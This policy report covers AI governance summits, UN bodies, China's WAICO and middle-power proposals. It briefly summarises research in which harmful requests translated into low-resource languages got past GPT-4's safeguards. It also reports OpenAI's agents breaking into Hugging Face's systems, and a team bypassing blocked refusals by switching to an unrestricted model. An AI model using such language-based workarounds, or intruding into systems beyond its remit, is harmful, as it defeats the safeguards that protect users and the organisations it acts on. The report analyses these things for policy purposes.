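The Paris declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) sets out six priorities: making AI accessible; keeping it open, ethical and safe; encouraging innovation without letting a few companies dominate the market; protecting workers; limiting environmental damage; and coordinating international governance. The signatories launched a platform for AI in the public interest and welcomed an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, to track AI's energy use. They also supported the UN's plans for a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI.

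The declaration deals with safety in one short paragraph. It praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments made there, and promises more work on risks to "information integrity", meaning false or misleading content. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories on the day. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later put the total at 64.

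Britain and the United States refused to sign, probably for nearly opposite reasons. HRD quotes a British government spokesperson saying that the declaration was not practical enough. Britain wanted more clarity about global governance and a more serious treatment of national security, and it denied that it was simply following the United States.

The Trump administration gave no detailed explanation. Vance's speech suggests that it disliked the emphasis on regulation, and it probably also disliked the support for UN bodies, gender equality and environmental goals. A declaration with more about security might therefore have won over Britain but not the United States.

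China had little reason to refuse to sign the declaration. Beijing already wanted open models, help for developing countries and a central role for the UN in AI governance, and the declaration supported all three. It placed no obligation on Chinese developers, so China's signature is weak evidence that it was willing to compromise. Fu Ying's complaints about American policy at a side event that week suggest that the mood had not improved.

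### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, was the first in the series to be held in the Global South. It lasted five days and attracted heads of state, technology executives and very large crowds. It fell in the same week as Chinese New Year, which was awkward because India hoped for a strong Chinese delegation.

The New Delhi declaration has seven themes, which India called "chakras". Each includes at least one voluntary project (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

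| Theme | Voluntary project | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Helping countries copy successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note | Shared tools, tests and best practices |
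| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Pooling research capacity |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | Spreading AI services to more of society |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce guide | Preparing workers for AI |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure guide | AI that uses less energy and other resources |

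The declaration gives none of these projects a budget or a deadline. For five of the seven themes, the countries only "take note" of the project, a phrase that in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval. They use slightly stronger wording for the Trusted AI Commons, the project closest to safety work, and "recognize" its development. If testers from many countries contributed to it, a small government could check a model without writing its own tests, but the declaration does not require developers to submit anything.

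The declaration gained supporters after the summit ended. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, first announced 86 countries and two international organisations as supporters. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives a total of 91. The foreign ministry's list now has 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

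The New Delhi declaration had wider support than the Paris one. Its supporters included 39 countries that were not on Canada's list for Paris, among them the United States, Britain, Russia, Israel and Iran. Seven countries from the Paris list are missing, including Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand, so India lost a few of the developing countries it hoped to speak for. But it won the support of the whole G7, a group of rich democracies, and nine of the ten members of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. The declaration was also the first since Bletchley that both the United States and China had endorsed.

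### Why both rivals could accept it

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the declaration was due on a Friday but appeared late on Saturday. The declaration praises "industry-led voluntary measures" and does not mention human rights, gender equality, market concentration or the UN's plans for AI, which the United States had probably disliked in Paris.

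The American government could also see a commercial opportunity in the theme of access. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States rejected centralised oversight of AI. He offered countries a different kind of sovereignty, in which they would build their own applications on American technology. "Complete technological self-containment is unrealistic for any country," he said. He was presenting the export policy of the American AI action plan as help for countries that wanted independence.

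China makes a similar offer through its 2025 governance plan and its companies' open-weight models. The US and Chinese governments could therefore both support wider access to AI while competing to supply it. A country can follow the declaration's recommendations by adopting a free Chinese model or by renting American computing power.

### What happened to the word "safety"?

The three declarations contain less and less about danger. The table counts words in the main text of each, excluding titles and lists of countries.

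| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries on the official list | 28 | 58 | 90 |
| United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses of "safety" | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Uses of "risk" or "risks" | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Main danger it describes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Risks to information integrity | None; it refers to "potential security aspects" |

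Counting uses of the word "safety" is a crude measure, since a government can test models carefully without using the word. The New Delhi declaration also calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. But the Bletchley declaration described what might go wrong, identified the models most likely to cause it, and said their developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" to prevent it. The New Delhi declaration does none of this, so it contains little that a government could quote to hold a developer to account.

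Indian and foreign developers made a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI, to help researchers study its effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to test their models better in underrepresented languages and cultures.

Testing in more languages could make AI safer as well as more useful. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave useful answers to 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, but to fewer than 1% in English. Developers have improved their models since then, but a safeguard that works only in English is easy to get around. India, whose constitution lists 22 official languages, has a good reason to look for such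 gaps. As Nolan describes it, the commitment is meant to make models reliable for more people, so it may or may not lead companies to test whether their models refuse dangerous requests.

### How independent is India?

To act as a bridge between the United States and China, India would need to be on reasonable terms with both, and neither should be able to coerce it. In AI, India depends far more on the United States than on China.

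The Indian government offers start-ups cheap access to 38,000 AI chips, according to Macron's speech in New Delhi (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*, 2026). Even if each chip were as fast as an Nvidia H100, the pool would have less than half the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger. Most of the chips come from American companies. The Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI used Nvidia chips from this pool to train its models, which India presents as an example of technological independence.

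India learned in January 2025 how vulnerable it was to US limits on chip exports. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put India in a middle tier of countries, with limits on the number of advanced chips they could buy. The Trump administration later dropped the rule, but a later president could try something similar.

American companies also provide much of India's cloud computing and a growing share of its AI services. Nolan lists a series of deals from the week of the summit:

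- Microsoft said that it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. It had already promised India $17.5 billion the year before.
- OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of a new data centre business owned by Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company. The chipmaker AMD will work with the same company on up to 200 megawatts of AI computing.
- Nvidia formed a venture with the Indian engineering company Larsen & Toubro to build what they call India's largest AI factory.
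- Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and said that India had become its second-largest market.

Indian companies promised even more. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani Group $100 billion by 2035. Data centres in India would give the country more control over its data and some bargaining power as a large customer. But they will probably run mostly on American chips, whoever owns them. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told the summit that governments and hospitals needed control of the "turn-on and turn-off button" for the AI they relied on. Washington can still cut off the supply of the most advanced chips through its export controls.

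### Joining Pax Silica

India moved closer to the United States on the sidelines of its own summit by joining Pax Silica, a group that Washington launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips and the materials and machines needed to make them. Nolan reports that the group already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, and describes its purpose as countering China's AI efforts. When the group first met, India was quarrelling with Washington over its purchases of Russian oil and did not attend.

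India had good reasons of its own to join a group that aims to reduce China's power over the supply chain. It wants a chip industry and does not want to rely on China for critical minerals. But it joined in the same week that it asked China to endorse its declaration, which undermined any claim to be neutral between the rivals.

Membership of Pax Silica does not guarantee India unlimited American chips. Singapore is also a member, but the American chip rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going there. India is not one of the five countries the rule singles out.

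### India and China

India's relations with China have been worse than its relations with the United States for most of the decade. In June 2020 a fight on the disputed Himalayan border between India and China killed 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers. India had already tightened its rules on Chinese investment, and after the fight it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. India and China agreed on border patrols in October 2024, and Modi visited China in August 2025 for the first time in seven years.

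India has been fairly pragmatic about Chinese AI. In January 2025 Vaishnaw said India would host DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian servers, which would keep users' data out of China. Around the same time, India's finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office computers. India's caution towards both countries could help with safety. It uses American closed models and Chinese open-weight ones, so it has reason to test both and could publish comparable results.

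India also chaired BRICS in 2026, while France chaired the G7. Holzbauer reports that the French presidency hoped to use the two positions to promote a "renewed multilateralism", with AI helping to develop the Global South. BRICS gives India a regular way to discuss AI with China, but the United States is not a member, and in July 2025 Trump threatened an extra 10% tariff on countries that supported the group's "anti-American policies". India can take ideas from one group to the other, but it cannot meet with both rivals in either one.

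These connections make India a good host. Few other countries could have got the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran to endorse the same text. Mediating between Washington and Beijing would require more, such as a private proposal that both discussed or a concession that one made at India's request. There is no public sign of either. India also appears to have had no part in the AI dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026.

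### Did the summits trade safety for breadth?

Critics think the summit series gave up its original purpose in order to attract more countries and investors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a missed opportunity to deal with the risks of AI. After the New Delhi summit, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that people in the corridors had discussed concerns ranging from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that these were missing from the official outcome. Some policymakers told Nolan that the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

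Defenders of the New Delhi approach can point to the list of countries that backed it, since a strict declaration without the United States or China would not cover the companies that build nearly all frontier models. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was encouraged that companies made any commitments at all, and hoped these would start a process leading to binding agreements. Developing countries also have a fair complaint about the earlier summits, because a government whose hospitals have no AI and little reliable electricity can reasonably care more about access than about how a model in California behaves.

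The history of the series only partly supports this defence. The United States and China both signed a strong warning at Bletchley, so rivalry alone does not make such a text impossible. By the Paris summit, the American government had changed and the hosts had different priorities. France and India cut most of the safety language, but the United States still refused to sign.

The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, but India may have removed more from the text than it needed to. Washington objected to global regulation and UN oversight, and the declaration had already left those out. The Trump administration was open to discussing some dangers. Its own action plan proposed testing frontier models for national security risks, and it later agreed to regular talks with China. India could probably have included a sentence on cyberattacks or biological weapons without losing either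 country's support. This is uncertain because the incidents that made American officials more worried about AI mostly happened after February 2026.

India's own preferences probably mattered too. Its national AI guidelines of November 2025 recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary measures before passing a new law on AI, so India had little reason to demand stricter language from its guests. It also had a reason to avoid alienating them, because Vaishnaw expected $200 billion of investment in AI and technology over two years.

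### After New Delhi

Macron still defended the third way in New Delhi. He said that "hegemony from any quarter is not a fatality," using "fatality" in the French sense of something unavoidable. He praised India for building small models that run on a phone and Europe for building large ones, and said both had chosen independence. In remarks that Business Today (2026) reported the day before, he admitted to "lagging behind" the two leading countries but insisted on still being in the race.

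The partnership has since moved towards trade and supply chains. In June 2026 Modi and Macron launched an Economic Security Dialogue, which India's Prime Minister's Office (2026) says will strengthen supplies of critical minerals and technology. This could slowly reduce both countries' dependence on the US and China, but it has little to do with how safely those two powers develop their models.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said in New Delhi that the Geneva meeting would focus on international law. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that he urged smaller countries to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) adds that Switzerland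 wants to emphasise participation by developing countries, as India did.

Safety will have a somewhat larger place, at least on the official agenda. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, spreading the benefits of AI and encouraging its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist and former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, in charge of the summit's scientific and diplomatic direction. The Swiss hosts will have to decide whether to ask the United States and China for a specific statement about dangerous models, at the risk of losing one of them, or to accept another text that both can sign without changing what they do.

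## Who else is trying to widen AI governance beyond two powers?

The United Nations, China and several middle powers are trying to give more countries a say in AI governance. Middle powers are states other than the US and China with enough wealth, talent or diplomatic weight to influence that governance. The UN has the widest membership, but its AI bodies can only study and discuss. China has founded an organisation with 38 members, and its companies give away powerful models. Middle powers control some things that both rivals need, but have rarely worked together to use them.

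### Two resolutions in 2024

In 2024 the UN General Assembly, where each of 193 countries has one vote, adopted two resolutions on AI. In March it adopted an American proposal on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which encouraged governments to support safeguards and testing, and called on them not to use AI systems that could not comply with human rights law. In July it adopted a Chinese proposal on helping developing countries get the computers, skills and institutions they need to use AI. The Chinese resolution also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that Chinese officials can quote against American export controls.

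The United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI, and the UN General Assembly adopted both without a vote. Agreement was fairly easy because the resolutions are not binding and leave out military AI. Even so, two years later it would be hard to imagine the United States supporting a Chinese resolution on AI.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve until February 2029 and publish a report every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss what to do about AI. Neither body can make rules, inspect a data centre or demand to see a model. Both depend largely on existing UN staff and voluntary contributions, while the UN is cutting its spending.

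The United States opposed the panel when the UN General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. The UN record shows 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 countries did not vote. According to WTOP (2026), America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour along with China and Russia, so the vote isolated Washington instead of splitting the world into two camps.

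*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's first report, which co-chairs Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa presented in July. The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. It also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. At that rate, the tasks would grow three- to eightfold between one annual report and the next.

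The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This makes the panel harder to attack as a world regulator, but governments still have to agree on how to act on its findings.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The main product was a summary of the discussion, written by the co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. It records widespread calls for more computing power, data and training in developing countries, but it commits nobody to paying for them. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about economic growth and the adoption of AI.

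More than 1,500 written submissions arrived before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but it has no mandate beyond that. Unless the Assembly renews the mandate, the panel could still be writing reports after the Dialogue that was supposed to discuss them has ended.

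Only the Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, and the United States and China can both veto them. When the Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system, according to Roytburg. Two days after the meeting, the United States and China announced their AI incident channel. It resembles the proposed alert system but connects only the two countries, so neither has promised to warn others, such as Brazil or Kenya, about a dangerous model.

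### Why does Washington object to the UN?

The United States has consistently rejected global governance of AI since Donald Trump returned to office. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (NBC News, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). Five months later in New Delhi, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that he would not accept a "globalist scheme".

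Washington has at least two reasons for this. It fears that China and Russia could use international bodies to shape standards against American companies, and it doubts some of the dangers that would justify global rules. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation".

These arguments would be stronger against a UN regulator than against the existing bodies, since a panel that makes no recommendations is far from centralised control. American officials do accept some international cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a State Department official was open to working with other countries on specific harms. So the administration might join a project on AI-assisted fraud or cyberattacks and still vote against the panel.

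China supports UN-based AI governance partly because it has to give up little in return. It does not have to open its data centres under either the panel or the Dialogue. CSIS argues that Beijing uses UN-based governance to blunt American leadership in AI and gain influence, especially where the United States has withdrawn. Chatham House, a British think tank, believes China could not accept an agreement giving outsiders access to its companies' confidential model weights and training methods. It also warns that UN negotiations tend to settle on whatever the least willing countries will accept.

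### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building a separate institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO operates outside the UN system.

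Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The founding members now number 38 and include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. India has not joined either, although it belongs to BRICS with several of the members.

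SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* cites a Chinese estimate that 37 of WAICO's members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. The estimate is generous, and more than two-fifths of the people in those countries live in China.

WAICO's founding agreement creates a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out. WAICO plans to train people, match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and support the UN's work. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a regional communications body that includes several WAICO members, adds harmonising technical standards to these plans. This may prove to be the most important function, because a country that builds its public services around one set of standards may find it expensive to switch to another.

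So far WAICO has little to show apart from its membership. On 9 November 2026 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, quoted by Xinhua, said that China had become the first country to ratify the agreement and was still working to get the organisation running. WAICO appears to have no published budget. The clearest offer is China's promise of about 5,000 training places for developing countries. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says China will provide them through centres linked to groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Divided evenly among WAICO's 37 other members, that would be about 135 places each, which is enough to staff a few government offices but too few to create an AI industry.

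A Chinese government research academy has also invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests of AI models. Like the Trusted AI Commons in the New Delhi declaration, the pooled tests could help countries that have no testers of their own, provided they cover dangerous abilities as well as performance.

### Open-weight models as diplomacy

China has probably done more to spread AI by releasing open-weight models than through any institution. Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the Shanghai conference. Chatham House says the model was close in quality to the leading American models and much cheaper to run.

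Alibaba's Qwen models have spread especially widely. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports more than three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open-weight Gemma models and 227 million for Meta's Llama in 2026. Chatham House puts total Qwen downloads at nearly one billion. Download counts are a poor measure of the number of users, because a company's software may download the same model thousands of times, but Qwen clearly has a large lead.

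Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, gave the Security Council an example of why foreigners value these models. When OpenAI's agents broke into his company's systems in the summer of 2026, his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests. The team instead used a Chinese open-weight model, whose lack of those restrictions would also have helped an attacker.

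A country with free access to a model's weights can still depend on foreign companies for the chips to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they need 1.4 terabytes of memory, as much as 18 Nvidia H100 chips have in total. A large bank or university could afford enough chips to run one copy. But a government that wanted to offer the model to millions of people would need thousands of chips, which it would have to buy or rent, often from American companies.

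Access to new Chinese models is also uncertain. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights. If Beijing stopped new downloads, a ministry that had built its services on Qwen would depend on a model that slowly became outdated.

### Inclusion or a Chinese-led bloc?

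The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) presents WAICO as an addition to the Bletchley Declaration, the G7's work and the UN's advisory body on AI, which it calls "partial and often exclusionary". The criticism has some merit, since Bletchley and the G7 did leave out most of the world. WAICO says any state can join.

Critics think China is trying to rewrite the rules in its favour. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Beijing is moving from exporting infrastructure to reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance, in ways that reflect its authoritarian interests. Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication, notes that the statements on WAICO do not discuss human rights. According to Chatham House, when Chinese officials promise to keep AI under "human control", they in practice mean control by Communist Party bodies.

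Both interpretations can be true, because a country can get useful help from an organisation that also increases China's influence. But a bloc needs a way to make its members act together, and WAICO does not seem to have one yet. Experts at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought WAICO was more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, considers China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful", but thinks Europe would be unwise to ignore it.

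Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group that India joined in February. Washington seems more worried about this than Beijing does. An August 2026 Reuters report, published in the Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, describes a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The draft says that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives", and that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It does not name China, and the State Department had not sent it when the story appeared.

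If Washington makes countries choose, it could create the bloc it fears. Many developing countries want both American chips and Chinese models, and most do not want to give up either. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of the five countries that the American chip rule of November 2026 singled out, are founding members of WAICO. Officials in those countries could reasonably see China as the more willing supplier, even though the rule was not a punishment for joining.

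How WAICO makes decisions will be better evidence of its purpose than the speeches at its launch. It would look more inclusive if other members could outvote China in the council, or if it trained people to run American and European systems as well as Chinese ones. Its critics would have a much stronger case if its standards worked only with Chinese products.

### What have middle powers proposed?

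Many middle powers worry that either rival could cut them off. In mid-2026 the Trump administration stopped access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* caused "a major panic among non-US thinkers on AI". Several countries that had joined Pax Silica sought reassurance that they could still use American frontier models. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had already said in January that countries should work together so that they don't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies).

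*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Adrien Abecassis, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes that a group of middle powers pool their money, talent and computing power to develop advanced AI. Nobody has yet done this on the scale of a frontier model. Switzerland's public universities released an open model called Apertus in 2025, and its largest version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but the gap suggests how much larger a joint project would have to be.

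The main obstacle to these efforts is a lack of money. The best-known shared fund is Current AI, a $400 million platform for AI in the public interest that Macron announced at the Paris summit. The Atlantic Council lists backers in ten countries, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Chile. Chatham House cites industry estimates that the hyperscalers' capital spending will reach $527 billion in 2026, or about $400 million every seven hours.

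Sharing computers may be more realistic, because countries can use them for many purposes besides training one model. In 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion towards a few "AI gigafactories", and it later planned up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If all five used chips as fast as an H100, they would have less than half the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. With newer chips, they could roughly match it. That would be enough for serious research and for testing other people's models, but hardly enough to overtake the American labs.

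Other proposals rely on diplomacy. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20*, Narendra Modi called for a global agreement on AI with human oversight and safeguards against misuse at the G20 meeting in Johannesburg in November 2025, where India also formed a technology partnership with Australia and Canada. Alex Amadori and colleagues go further in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposing a coalition that would restrict dangerous research at home and put trade pressure on countries that refuse to do the same. The pressure would grow with each new member, until even the United States and China had more to gain by joining than by staying out.

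A coalition like that would need most of its members to accept heavy economic losses. Chatham House observes that middle powers have become less keen on strict governance because they are anxious about access to frontier technology. Their dependence on others for that technology therefore makes them afraid to organise, even though it is also their reason for doing so.

### What leverage do they have?

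Middle powers own or control several things that AI developers need. The table shows how they might use them.

| Source of leverage | Who has it | Possible use | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaking tools and memory | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Supply only factories whose chips meet agreed safety conditions | The US or China can retaliate |
| Markets | The European Union, India | Require safety tests before a company can sell a model | Companies can delay or withhold products |
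| Talent | Britain, Canada, France, India | Pay researchers to test models for the public | Researchers can move abroad |
| Energy and building sites | The United Arab Emirates, Norway, Canada | Allow new data centres only if inspectors can visit | Companies can build elsewhere |

The EU already uses its market in this way. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models sold in Europe, wherever they are based, to assess and reduce severe risks, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. Most major AI companies have accepted a voluntary code on how to comply. But Chatham House finds that few countries outside Europe have copied the EU's approach, and that the EU has become more worried about competitiveness.

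The Dutch company ASML has the most concentrated leverage. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the smallest features on a chip. TSMC needs them to make Nvidia's AI chips. ASML also sells older machines to Chinese chipmakers and services the equipment it has already sold. The Dutch government, which licenses exports, could therefore put pressure on both the US and China.

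If the Netherlands wanted every new AI chip to contain a meter that could help verify a limit on training, it could license new chipmaking machines only for factories that agreed to include one. TSMC would then have to ask Nvidia to change its designs. China does not have the most advanced machines, but the Dutch could attach the same condition to spare parts and repairs for its older ones. Refusing repairs would have an effect much sooner than refusing new machines, because factories can keep using the machines they already own.

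The Netherlands would run large risks if it tried this alone. The move would hurt Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories buy ASML's machines, before it hurt any AI developer in California. ASML makes an important part of the machines' light source in San Diego, so Washington could block its export. China could retaliate too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. Beijing then blocked exports from the company's factory in China, European carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended their order within weeks.

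The Dutch have used ASML's position mainly to support American policy. Under American pressure, they never let the company ship its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 they also restricted some older ones. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica. A coalition that included Japan, Germany and South Korea would be harder to punish, since each supplies something the others cannot easily replace. But its members would first have to agree on a demand they were willing to make of both Washington and Beijing.

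### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying persuasion first. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The G20's members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, including the United States, China and most of the larger middle powers. But it works by consensus and cannot enforce what it agrees.

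Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported that AI was not a priority for him. By September he was offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In November Britain's AI Security Institute warned him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He was also dealing with a cyberattack on the government department that pays pensions and benefits, which officials suspected had involved AI.

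The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI is a force for good, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Washington and Beijing could probably both sign the first guardrail, since Xi often talks about human control and Trump said in November that he wanted at least minimum guardrails. The third would be harder for China if it meant giving foreigners its companies' model weights. But testers can learn a lot by questioning a model without seeing its weights, which might allow a compromise. The last guardrail conflicts with open-weight models, which no developer can keep from criminals. If Britain insisted on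 a strict version, it would be asking China to stop releasing open-weight models, its most successful form of AI diplomacy.

The United States may object to the whole idea of a British compact. The G20 produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) in September under the US presidency, and that document opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. Britain could present its own compact as a voluntary statement by governments, with no new body to enforce it. That would answer part of the American objection but make Britain's compact easier to ignore.

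Britain's claim to be an honest broker is open to question. It was a founding member of Pax Silica, and Burnham's office says he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before his announcement and planned to speak to OpenAI's, but doesn't mention a conversation with any Chinese developer. However, Britain did bring China to Bletchley, and its institute has technical knowledge that most governments lack. Burnham has offered to share that knowledge with other countries and promised that the institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

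## Would including more countries make AI safer?

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence counted which countries had taken part in seven prominent efforts to govern AI, including the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The report uses this count to argue that more voices should shape the rules for AI. It also argues that the rules must "span the globe to be effective". The first claim is about fairness and the second is about safety, so evidence for one may not support the other.

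### Who is missing?

Most of the countries missing from all seven efforts are poor. All 29 countries in the UN's Western group had joined at least one, but 48 of 54 African countries, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean had joined none.

The count makes the exclusion look somewhat worse than it was. The seven countries that had joined all seven efforts were the members of the G7, and one of those efforts was a G7 statement that only members could sign. The advisory body also did not count the UN's own work, such as the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, or credit countries for what the European Union or African Union had done on their behalf.

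Many more countries have since taken part. Ninety have endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and 163 sent delegations to the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. But signing a declaration does not give a country much influence over its contents. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, found that more than 100 countries had "no meaningful voice" in AI governance.

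### Which dangers need everyone?

The advisory body argues that AI needs global governance because its effects cross borders. The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 shows how quickly digital harm can spread between countries. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), describes how it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. It used a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, and the American and British governments blamed North Korean hackers.

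No British hospital had any say over that tool. But Microsoft had published a fix two months before the WannaCry attack, and computers that had installed it were safe. The victims needed a warning and someone to update their machines much more than they needed to take part in negotiations. The advisory body recommended a twice-yearly policy dialogue at which governments could voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. These meetings might help governments learn from a similar attack, but they would be far too slow to stop one.

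Different dangers need different groups of countries to act:

| Danger | Who has to act | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer loses control of a new frontier model | The United States, China and a few companies | They train nearly all frontier models |
| A false warning from an AI system starts a nuclear war | The nine countries with nuclear weapons | Only they can launch one |
| Someone uses AI to help make a pathogen | Model developers, and every country whose companies sell synthetic DNA | A criminal can order from the least careful seller |
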